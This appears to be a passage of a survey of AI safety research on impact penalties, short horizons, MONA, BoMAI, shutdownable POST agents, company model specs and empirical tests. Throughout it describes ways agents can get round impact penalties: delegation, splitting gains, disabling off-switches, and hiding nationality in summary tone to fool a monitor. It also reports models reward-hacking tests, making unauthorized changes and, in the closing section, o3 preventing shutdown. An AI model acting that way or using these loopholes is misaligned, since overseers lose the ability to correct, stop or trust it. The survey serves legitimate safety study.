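d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline → s) − R(now → s), 0)

N is the number of possible states, s runs over all of them, and R is 1 for a state that the agent can reach and 0 for one that it can't. (A discounted version gives partial credit for states that take longer to reach.)

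Suppose a room has 100 possible states, and a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out, makes 60 states unreachable, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.60. Pushing it to the side makes only 5 unreachable, for a penalty of 0.05. If neither push can be exactly undone, the simpler measure gives both a penalty of 1. In the experiment, the simpler measure scored 0 on the box task with every baseline, while relative reachability scored nearly as high as possible.

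Relative reachability does not penalize an agent for gaining options. An agent that picks up a master key or disables its own off-switch loses no options, so it incurs no penalty.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random and which it doesn't have to pursue. The penalty depends on how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve them, in either direction:

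Score(a) = R(a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

R(a) is the task reward for action a, and λ is the weight on the penalty. Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Qᵢ(nothing) is how well it could do if it instead did nothing for one step and then pursued the goal as well as possible.

Suppose a robot has to fetch a toolbox, and its auxiliary goals are looking after vases, making widgets and sweeping. A caretaker has put down his master key and will pick it up again in a moment. The robot can take the long way round, go straight through a vase, or grab the key and cut through a locked office. With illustrative numbers and λ = 1:

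| Action | Vases | Widgets | Sweeping | Total change | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long way round | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| Through the vase | 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Take the key | 14 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 1 | 0.50 |

The robot takes the long way round. The key gets the largest penalty because access to every room would help with all three goals. If the penalty counted only losses, taking the key would score 1 and the robot would take it. Penalizing gains directly addresses instrumental convergence, because anything that helps with most goals will also change the robot's ability to pursue the auxiliary ones.

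Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. An ordinary learning agent failed the first three. Relative reachability, with the never-acted baseline, failed on the off-switch and the vase. Attainable utility preservation passed all five when the agent could plan ahead with a perfect model of the world. Its auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough.

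In 2020 Turner and two colleagues applied the method to SafeLife, a set of simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which an agent can easily destroy patterns of living cells on its way to a goal. These worlds are much larger than gridworlds, so the agent had to learn the Q values because they could not be calculated exactly. With a single random auxiliary goal, it still completed its tasks and avoided many side effects. This was an advance on gridworlds, but SafeLife is still a game with fixed rules.

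### Ways around the penalty

The toolbox example depends on the caretaker coming back. If the key hung on an unguarded hook, the robot could take it one step later, so doing nothing would barely reduce its abilities and the penalty for taking the key would nearly vanish. Turner and colleagues calculate a similar case in which the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth one point per step, and each later step counts 0.4% less than the one before. Staying on forever is then worth 250 points. The robot will shut down unless it disables the off-switch within two steps. If it disables the switch at once, the penalty before scaling is only 1, because it could still have disabled the switch a step later.

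Their remedy is to compare what happens after several steps of inaction. By then, the idle robot is off and the penalty is large. This doesn't help with the key on the hook, which is still one step away however long the robot waits.

Splitting a large gain into small steps can also reduce the penalty. Suppose one opportunity would multiply all of the robot's abilities by ten. The change divided by the current total is 9, so the penalty is 9λ. If the robot instead takes 24 successive opportunities that each increase its abilities by 10%, it ends up nearly ten times as capable, and the penalties total only 2.4λ. The total is lower because the formula divides each gain by the robot's current abilities, which grow with every step. Dividing by a fixed number would prevent this, and a later version of the method divides by the number of auxiliary goals.

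Delegation is harder to prevent. The penalty depends on what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent can build a second agent that it doesn't control and let that one acquire resources instead. Naiff and Goel, again following Armstrong, conclude that this gets around a rule against gaining abilities, but not a rule against losing them. The agent could also persuade a person to act for it. A measure based on the state of the world, such as the one that tracks billions of quantities, counts a helper's effects the same way as the agent's own. But many AIs that each have a low impact by such a measure could have a large impact together.

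All of these measures also rely on the agent's own predictions. An agent could lower its penalty by adopting a model of the world in which its plans change very little, and Naiff and Goel found hardly any research on how to prevent this. Mild optimization would help, since an agent that searches less hard is less likely to find this kind of loophole.

### Work that is supposed to change things

People want AI to cure diseases and invent things, which are large changes. A penalty based only on the size of an AI's impact would discourage a cure as well as a plague. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that even the news that an AI had done something might affect economic policy and the future of AI. There may therefore be no value of μ, the penalty's weight, that is safe and still allows useful work. A designer could start with a huge μ and lower it until the AI does something useful, but even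 after many cautious reductions, the next one might take the AI straight from useless to dangerous.

"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" suggests a way to allow particular large effects on purpose. Suppose people need to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One AI calculates the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one, and each is designed to consider only situations in which the other is switched off. In those situations the laser would miss anyway, so giving the right coordinate has little impact. Both AIs are in fact running, so people can use the two coordinates to aim the laser and deflect the asteroid. The method is clever but narrow, because it fails if either AI can detect that the other is running.

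Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, worked out what the right trade-off would be under simplified conditions. An assistant doesn't know its true objective, but at each step there is a probability p that a person will reveal it. Until then, the assistant does best by maximizing

(1 − p) × (average reward) + p × (average ability to pursue the possible objectives)

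Similarly, a taxi driver without a passenger waits where he can quickly reach many likely customers. If p is 0.1, future ability gets a tenth of the weight.

This supports keeping options open, but it doesn't support penalizing gains, because the formula rewards any increase in ability. The reason for penalizing gains is a separate concern about control. Turner and colleagues warn that a real assistant might use its power to prevent people from correcting it, which they assume doesn't happen in their model.

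They also warn that treating a reward function as the agent's goal, as this whole approach does, can be misleading, for the reasons in Turner's essay on reward. A developer who knows the right trade-off may still not know how to train a system that wants to make it.

### Side effects of language-model agents

Researchers have been slow to apply impact measures to modern systems. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argued that the measures applied only to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, because an agent on the open internet can't observe the full state of its surroundings. Much of the newer work measures how often language-model agents cause side effects.

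*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made a change that nobody had authorized in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these cases involved ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward an email when two had the same subject line. The models were supposed to ask which one, but on such tasks they went ahead without asking 38.8% of the time. On clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. The figures don't measure harm, and some of the changes may have been harmless or even welcome.

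*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would use extra fuel to avoid a side effect. Nine models drove tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, they could drive over it using no extra fuel or swerve, which usually took 2 units from a tank of about 200. When the instructions listed morality among the things the crew would be scored on, five of the six reasoning models killed the animal less than 6% of the time. Without that line, all six did so more than 84% of the time. They almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls and the fuel charges. The game's prompt did include the statement that anything except a rock "is flattened for free", which may have encouraged them to drive over animals. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that a model that can discuss the value of animals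 will protect them when its task doesn't mention them.

Recent tests also use a different baseline. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which covers coding agents, counts an outcome as unintended only if, among other conditions, a careful and competent agent could have finished the task without it. For example, a task may require making a script executable, but it usually doesn't require letting every user of the machine edit it. This baseline solves the winding road problem, since a careful driver steers, and it allows large changes that the task requires. However, somebody has to judge what a careful agent would do. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that evaluators often can't anticipate side effects before an agent attempts the task, and therefore recommends a separate check of everything the agent did. Reversibility still matters in such judgements. On the scale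 in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), accidentally closing a program scores 50 out of 100 for severity, and deleting critical files scores 100.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation itself. They replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from weaker models acting as overseers, and the agent picks the action with the highest value of

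U(a) − λ × Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

where qᵢ is an overseer's score and a₀ is a cautious default action. The penalty sits outside the agent, so nobody has to train the agent to want it. Nobody has to guess λ either, because it rises after each violation and falls after safe actions until violations settle near a chosen rate.

A test of this approach used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of games in which unethical acts are labeled. Five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checked for problems such as harm and dishonesty.

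| Rule | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

Violations fell by about two fifths with no visible loss in performance, but bringing the violation rate close to 5% removed most of the agent's gain over always playing safe. These averages come from ten runs of one game. The method also needs someone to report each violation, and it controls only the long-run rate. Overman and Bayati accept that this makes it less suitable for very rare catastrophes, where λ would rise only after the damage was done.

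## Limits on time and on the task

An agent with an impact penalty has to predict consequences that may spread for years. A designer could instead try to build an agent that gives no weight to what happens in those years. Money and computing power usually take time to yield benefits, so an agent whose goals end today has little reason to start a ten-year plan to buy data centres.

### Four ways to shorten a horizon

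A system's horizon is how far into the future it cares about consequences, or how far into the future its developer takes them into account when training it. A proposal for a short horizon could mean any of the following.

- **A deadline in the goal.** The score counts only what happens before a fixed time.
- **Discounting.** Later rewards count, but each step of delay shrinks them by the same factor.
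- **Short-sighted training.** The developer adjusts the model's behaviour using only what follows soon after each action.
- **A task that ends.** The system does one job and stops, and nothing carries over to the next job.

Deadlines and discounting are part of an agent's goal. Short-sighted training is part of the process that shapes the agent, and it may leave it with a goal nobody intended. Whether the system stops running depends on how people operate it, whatever its goal is.

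A deadline alone doesn't prevent drastic action before it. Suppose a company tells a trading agent to have as much money as possible in its account at 5 pm on Friday. Careful trading would add $2,000. The agent could also borrow $1 million in the company's name at a ruinous interest rate, with repayment due on Monday. The loan scores 500 times as much because the repayment on Monday doesn't count. Without the deadline, the agent would subtract the repayment and turn the loan down. So the deadline rules out slow plans to dominate the market, but it also removes the agent's reason to avoid losses that come later. The deadline gives less protection as agents become able to do more before it.

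Discounting has no such cliff. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value, and one a hundred steps away for about 1/37,600. A large enough distant reward can still win. Suppose an agent can take 1 point now and shut down, or spend this step disabling its off-switch and then collect half a point at every later step forever. Disabling the switch is worth

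0.5 × γ/(1 − γ)

which is more than 1 whenever γ is above 2/3. At γ = 0.5 the agent takes the point and shuts down, and at γ = 0.9 disabling the switch is worth 4.5 points. The conjecture by Turner and colleagues about accumulating resources, which Thorstad quotes, accordingly concerns agents with γ close to 1. Unfortunately, long jobs need a γ close to 1 too. At 0.9, a reward for finishing a job of a thousand steps is worth practically nothing at the start, so the agent has almost no reason to begin.

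### The sealed room

Another approach combines a goal that covers a single session with a physical barrier that ends the session before the agent can affect anything outside. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes such a system, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), and proves that under certain assumptions it will eventually have no incentive to gain power over the outside world.

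BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1. Each session, or episode, has a limited number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn 0. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize reward in the current episode only. It could affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then its rewards for the episode are final. Persuading the operator to buy it a data centre would therefore not increase the reward it is maximizing.

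This works only if BoMAI learns correctly what determines its reward. It learns from experience, and two theories may fit that experience equally well. One is that its reward is the number the operator types, and the other is that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could change later. As long as nobody has changed the stored number, both theories predict every past reward correctly. But under the second theory, BoMAI has a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside that would eventually change the stored number.

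Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. If the outside world can't affect the current rewards, a theory can leave it frozen until the episode ends and compute the changes afterwards. If it can, the theory has to simulate the room and the world at once, which takes more memory. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a theory's initial weight by β, which is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, a theory that needs six more units than another starts with a millionth of the weight, other things being equal.

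According to the safety theorem, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onward BoMAI will always plan with a theory that gives it no reason to influence the outside world. The proof assumes that a correct theory of the world is among those BoMAI considers, that accurate but dangerous theories need more memory than a correct one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer.

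A separate theorem covers BoMAI's ability, because a machine that did nothing would also be unambitious. In some episodes a human mentor chooses BoMAI's actions, which helps it learn. The probability of such episodes falls toward zero, and BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

The assumption that a theory with a dangerous incentive needs more memory than one without it is plausible but unproven. Cohen and colleagues found that, among learning programs scoring above the median on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the simulated environment, but this finding is only loosely related to the assumption. BoMAI also cannot be run in practice, because it would have to simulate the whole world under a huge number of theories.

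The theorem's guarantee is also only asymptotic, so it gives no date by which BoMAI becomes safe. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, probably long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This seems reasonable, but it is a guess about the order in which a very capable system would learn things.

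An agent indifferent to the outside world has no incentive to protect it. BoMAI is rewarded for convincing the operator, who may not be able to tell a correct answer from a persuasive one. Cohen and colleagues think people could fix this by trial and error, for example by asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best case against its earlier proposal. That would work for a faulty proof, but less well for a drug whose harms appeared only after thousands of people had taken it. BoMAI could also threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing.

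### Rewarding only the next step

An AI confined to a sealed room is not much use to a customer who wants it to run a warehouse. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that limits training instead. Researchers at Google DeepMind designed the method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers wouldn't want.

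Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action according to its immediate reward plus the expected rewards that follow. MONA replaces the later rewards with a judgement:

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer, a person or another model, estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what the step led to. The system can therefore learn to take steps that help much later, but only if the overseer can see why they are a good idea.

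Suppose a model has to write tests for a program and then write code that passes them. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Tests written | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Total under ordinary training | What counts for the tests under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the next step, writing the code, easier. Under MONA, the reward for the code doesn't affect how the model learns to write tests, so training favours thorough ones.

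Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model. The reward for tests depended only on whether they were valid and correct, not on whether they checked the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too simple. Its measured reward rose while its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA led to lower measured reward but better code. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve, and they suspect that this affected how it learned.

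In a second experiment, the same model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loans using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, and comparing the applicant's income with their expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and the swap did not affect its performance.

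The third experiment used a gridworld with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into the hole and lost 0.01 for every step, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, but agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in both. Fully short-sighted agents with accurate approval pushed in one box. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, agents needed a somewhat longer planning horizon to do the task at all, but some horizons still gave good results without cheating.

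The approval has to come from a prediction. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based it on the loan decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the cheating came back, because the summary writer learned to choose a tone that influenced the copy. They also warn about asking a prediction market for approval, because traders might spot the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and so encourage the trick without anyone having understood it.

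MONA's main drawback is that it can lose good ideas that the overseer doesn't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging that move in advance would probably have disapproved, so MONA would be unlikely to teach it. The experiments don't measure this loss. In the code and loan tasks, the reward lost under MONA came from cheating, so these were favourable cases for the method. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems because they think people can still mostly detect and correct those systems' mistakes.

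MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that prints the expected answers or flattering the overseer. The developer has to choose steps small enough to judge, which may be very small for a highly capable system. MONA removes only the reinforcement that rewards long schemes, so a model that has picked up a long-term goal elsewhere, such as in pretraining, may still pursue it.

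### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could consist of many services rather than a single agent. Each service would do a bounded task with a fixed budget and then deliver its result, so none would need a goal beyond its own task. For example, a company looking for a new drug might use one service to search the literature, another to propose molecules, a third to design trials and a fourth to look for flaws in the design.

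Drexler argues that a collection of narrow tools can handle unforeseen problems, contrary to the usual objection, because developing a new service is itself a service. If AI can automate that work, the collection can expand to cover any task people want done, and AI can speed up its own improvement without any system trying to improve itself. He also argues that a highly skilled system need not have broad goals. A translation system can be trained with enormous amounts of computation until it is superhuman at translation and still do nothing else.

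But someone has to decide which service to call next. Suppose the drug company adds a manager program to raise its market share over ten years. The program reads each result, orders the next task and keeps notes. Each service still stops when its job is done, but the system as a whole now pursues a ten-year goal, and it could order more computing power or lobbying as readily as more molecules. Drexler proposes that planning services suggest options, other services criticise them, and people choose. The long-term goal then stays with people, as long as they have the time and understanding to choose.

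Long-term aims could also arise without a manager. The loan experiment with the frozen copy is a small example. The summary writer and the decision maker had separate jobs and neither had to plan beyond its own, but the nationality trick still appeared because the summary writer's training depended on the final decision. A company that trains each service on the profit of the whole business would create the same incentive on a larger scale. Judging each service only on its own output would avoid this, but the services would work together less well.

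Drexler seems right that an AI system can have a wide range of abilities without a long-term goal. Whether AI services stay bounded in practice depends on how much of the planning customers hand over to them. Customers who want AI to work for long periods without supervision have a reason to hand over more.

### No preference about when it stops

A system with a long-term goal would be less dangerous if it had no preference about when people switched it off. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he calls POST. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. A POST agent might prefer a ten-day life with more paperclips to a ten-day life with fewer, but it has no preference between any ten-day life and any twenty-day life.

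Having no preference between the two lives is different from valuing them equally. If an agent valued them equally, adding one paperclip to the longer life would make the agent prefer it, and the agent might then resist shutdown. Thornley compares the pattern he wants to a choice of ice cream. A person might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Similarly, no improvement to one life would make a POST agent prefer it to a life of a different length. Such an agent violates completeness, the first of the four conditions that Bales examined.

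The real world rarely offers a choice between certain outcomes, so Thornley adds further conditions, from which he derives a rule called Neutrality+. For each possible length of life, the agent works out how well it expects to do if its life has that length. It then adds up these values and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose a paperclip maker can leave its off-switch alone or give up one paperclip to block it:

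| | Paperclips in a short life | Paperclips in a long life | Chance of a long life | Expected paperclips | Neutrality+ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch | 10 | 100 | 10% | 19 | 110 |
| Block the switch | 9 | 99 | 90% | 90 | 108 |

An ordinary maximizer blocks the switch. The Neutrality+ agent leaves it alone because blocking would leave it with one fewer paperclip whether its life is short or long, and it gives no weight to the better odds of a long life. The proposal is attractive because it works even for an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. The protection depends on blocking reducing the number of paperclips. Without that loss, the totals would be equal and the rule would not favour either option.

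An agent with incomplete preferences may be open to exploitation through a series of trades, which could give it a reason to complete its preferences. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid exploitation by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to such a plan irrational, but engineers only need it to be possible to build an agent that does so.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way to train for POST. Their agents collected coins in gridworlds, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. The agent played the same gridworld repeatedly, with no memory of its earlier choices, and the reward for a coin was

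λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could collect in a life of the length it chose, a is how many times it has already chosen that length, i is the number of the current round and k is the number of available lengths. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long life in both of the first two rounds. In the third round, the best long life gets a reward of 0.9 and the best short one about 1.11. The agent gets more reward by varying its choices, but it can't remember what it chose before, so its best strategy is to choose at random.

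The researchers trained agents on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others. They measured neutrality, where 1 means an even split between the two lengths. They also measured usefulness, the share of the available coins that an agent collects given the length it chose. With two different training algorithms, the agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality and 0.74 and 0.75 on usefulness. Their usefulness was 11% and 18% higher than that of agents with an ordinary reward, perhaps because random choices kept them from memorising the training gridworlds. A language model answering written versions of the problem scored 0.96 on neutrality and 1.0 on usefulness. The neutrality scores make the choices look more even than they were, since an agent that picks the same length 79% of the time still scores about 0.74.

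A further test, reported in an online post about *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, is closer to the real concern. Two language models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. Training cut the average probability that they would do so by about half, from 0.62 to 0.30 for the Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for the Llama model. Before training, influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts, and afterwards on 1% or fewer. This is good evidence that the effect of training carries over to a new situation, but an agent that gave something up to interfere with its off-switch nearly a third of the time could not be called shutdownable.

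In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that such agents give up too much performance. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 right away, or a coin worth 1,000 if it first presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects 1,000. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 501. It still gets a perfect usefulness score, because its results are compared only with those of other runs of the same length. Thorstad likens the agent to a man who reasons that he'll be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

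Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, because an agent that always chose the longer life might resist shutdown. How much this loss of usefulness matters depends on what counts as shutdown. If being hit by a lorry counts, the milk robot from the first section would ignore that risk and take the busy road. The designer could instead count only the off-switch. A wrecked robot's life would then count as continuing without any milk, so the robot would take the footbridge. The loss remains in jobs where the agent is supposed to keep itself running, such as by renewing the lease on its own server. Where people decide how long the agent runs, the loss should be small.

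Thorstad also doubts that agents will resist shutdown when it matters most. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. An agent asked to shut down can likewise infer that people expect something bad to happen if it continues, and if it cares about their wishes, it has a reason to comply. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for example, inserts a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work to test whether models comply. But Thornley presents POST as a third line of defence, for cases where developers have failed both to give an agent the right goals and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Such an agent may give no weight to what people want, whereas the dog obeys because it cares to some degree what its owner wants.

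## Limits written for today's models, and how well they hold

Quantilizers, impact penalties and POST agents are still mostly research projects. The companies that sell language models rely more on written descriptions of how a model should behave, which they publish and train the model to follow. These documents mainly set an authorized scope, meaning the actions a model may take and the systems and resources it may use for a task.

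### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI published its latest Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the company reorganised it around five values: fidelity to human intent, reducing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's constitution*. Askell and Carlsmith wrote most of it, with help from colleagues and several Claude models. Carlsmith also wrote the report on power-seeking discussed earlier. Anthropic treats the constitution as the "final authority" on Claude's behaviour, so all other training and instructions are supposed to be consistent with it.

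In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new Model Spec with the previous version and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic puts more weight on character and virtue. But both companies address the risk of a model pursuing goals beyond its task, acquiring resources or influence, or serving the developer's revenue.

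According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives" to the Spec in September 2025. Under the 2025 text, a model may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and the Spec itself. It may not adopt other goals as ends in themselves, such as enforcing the law, avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power.

The phrase "as ends in themselves" matters because the theory of instrumental convergence predicts that systems will seek resources as a means to other goals. OpenAI covers means in a separate principle, under which a model keeps to an agreed scope of work, as a consultant would. The user has to agree, explicitly or implicitly, to "permitted actions, subgoals, and costs". If a user approves $50 of rented computing power, a model that spends $500 has exceeded its scope even if it finishes the job sooner. Implicit agreement is harder to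 determine. A user who writes "get this working tonight, whatever it takes" may or may not have agreed to spend $500.

Anthropic treats resources and influence as a question of power. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to give very high priority to not gaining or keeping power in unauthorized ways, and to not undermining people's ability to correct AI systems or shut them down. They also hope Claude will be restrained in using power and willing to refuse it. If Claude can't complete a task within its limits, they would much rather it say so than get around a safeguard. This preference is aimed at the broomstick's problem, since it gives the model an acceptable way to fail.

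Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants its models to pursue company revenue as a goal. OpenAI's "No other objectives" section rules this out, and OpenAI also commits, as described earlier, to optimizing responses for the user's benefit. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude that good work for customers supports Anthropic's commercial success, but they don't want Claude to value that success for its own sake. They do want Claude to weigh legal, financial and reputational harm to Anthropic. It is not obvious how Claude should combine these instructions, and Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* lists the treatment of Anthropic's interests among the unresolved questions.

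These clauses concern the developer's revenue, not the operator's. When a shop tells a model to sell more shoes, doing so becomes part of the task, and both documents allow it within limits.

### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI appears to have loosened a limit in one revision to its Model Spec. It moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from the root level, where no instruction can override it, to the user level, where a user or operator can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he relays an assessment from Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already authorize.

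If it does make a difference, the market may not correct any misuse. In the 2025 text, OpenAI explained that it gives operators a lot of freedom because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose out to competitors. Competition can put pressure on an operator whose customers are unhappy, but it does much less when an operator waives the rule on side effects to save time and harms someone who has never used the product.

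Other revisions are stricter. The new text tells models not to get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly, which was one of the loopholes in impact measures. A new section asks them to support oversight, correction and shutdown. Models must also treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation, a training run or an evaluation. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, because if those are real, the direct effects must be too. Anthropic's constitution similarly asks Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal or that a safeguard doesn't apply.

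All of this describes what the companies want. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated guidelines. In OpenAI's published tests of compliance with the Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models mostly scored in the mid-to-high 80s. But those tests cover only text conversations. They exclude agentic work, where a model uses tools, acts over many steps, and has the most opportunity to exceed its scope.

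### Keeping a quantity within a range

A model can break a limit even when doing so brings no advantage. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four simple text environments where the best strategy was moderation. At each step, the model saw the current quantities, its rewards and the full history of the run, and replied with one or two whole numbers. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps.

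In one environment, the model had to keep a quantity near a target, as a body regulates its temperature. The model earned 1 point for every unit it added. When the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance, including the first 10. Random changes lowered the quantity by 1 per step on average, so adding about 1 unit per step would usually keep it in range. If the model added 5 units per step, the quantity would be about 12 units too high after three steps. The model would then earn 5 points per step for adding units and lose 120 for the distance from the target.

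Another environment contained a renewable resource, such as a fish stock, that could not exceed 20 units. If h is the harvest and P the stock before it, the next stock is the smaller of 20 and

(P − h + 1)^1.1

If the stock starts at 20 units, a model that takes 5 leaves 15, and the stock grows back to 20. It can repeat this for 100 steps and collect 500 units. A model that takes all 20 at once leaves a stock that regrows by only 1 unit per step, so it collects 119. A penalty for uneven harvests makes the greedy strategy even worse.

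The other two environments required the models to balance two quantities. In one, each quantity brought diminishing returns, and the model could add at most 10 units per step in total. If it put all 10 into the same quantity every time, by the last step it would earn less than 1 point for its harvest and lose 494 for the imbalance. The models saw the separate rewards, so they had the information to notice this.

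Some runs went well throughout. In many others, the models behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then went wrong, long before the history filled their context windows. Sometimes they pushed a quantity far above its target, in some cases by ever larger amounts. They also neglected one of two objectives or oscillated pointlessly. Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that these failures systematically resemble runaway optimization.

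The models' behaviour resembles a maximizer's, but the cause may be different. A maximizer exceeds a limit because it expects to gain something, whereas these models lost points by doing so. Pihlakas and Kuriakose found that the models tended to repeat their own earlier actions regardless of the consequences, and they say the runaway behaviour could be a variation of this tendency. If a model has just written 3, 4, 5 and 6, then 7 is a natural continuation of the text, even if it lowers the score.

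A fairly simple test of whether the models were imitating their own earlier actions would be to show a model only the current state, since the tasks don't require the history. If the escalation disappeared, imitation would be the likely cause, but if it continued, the model would seem to have some tendency to seek more. The researchers identified the patterns by reading the logs, not with an automatic measure, and both models are now well behind the best available. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the goals of current systems. It is better evidence that a correctly specified, satiable goal may not keep a system within its limits, since a system can overshoot a limit without having any reason to.

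### Shutdown tests and an unrequested mine

Resistance to shutdown would be more direct evidence of the behaviour the theory predicts. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave OpenAI's o3 a series of simple problems and triggered a shutdown before the model had finished them. The model prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still prevented it in 7 of 100.

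Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the model's instructions conflicted, because it had been told both to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they added a statement that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The resistance disappeared in the models they tested, including o3.

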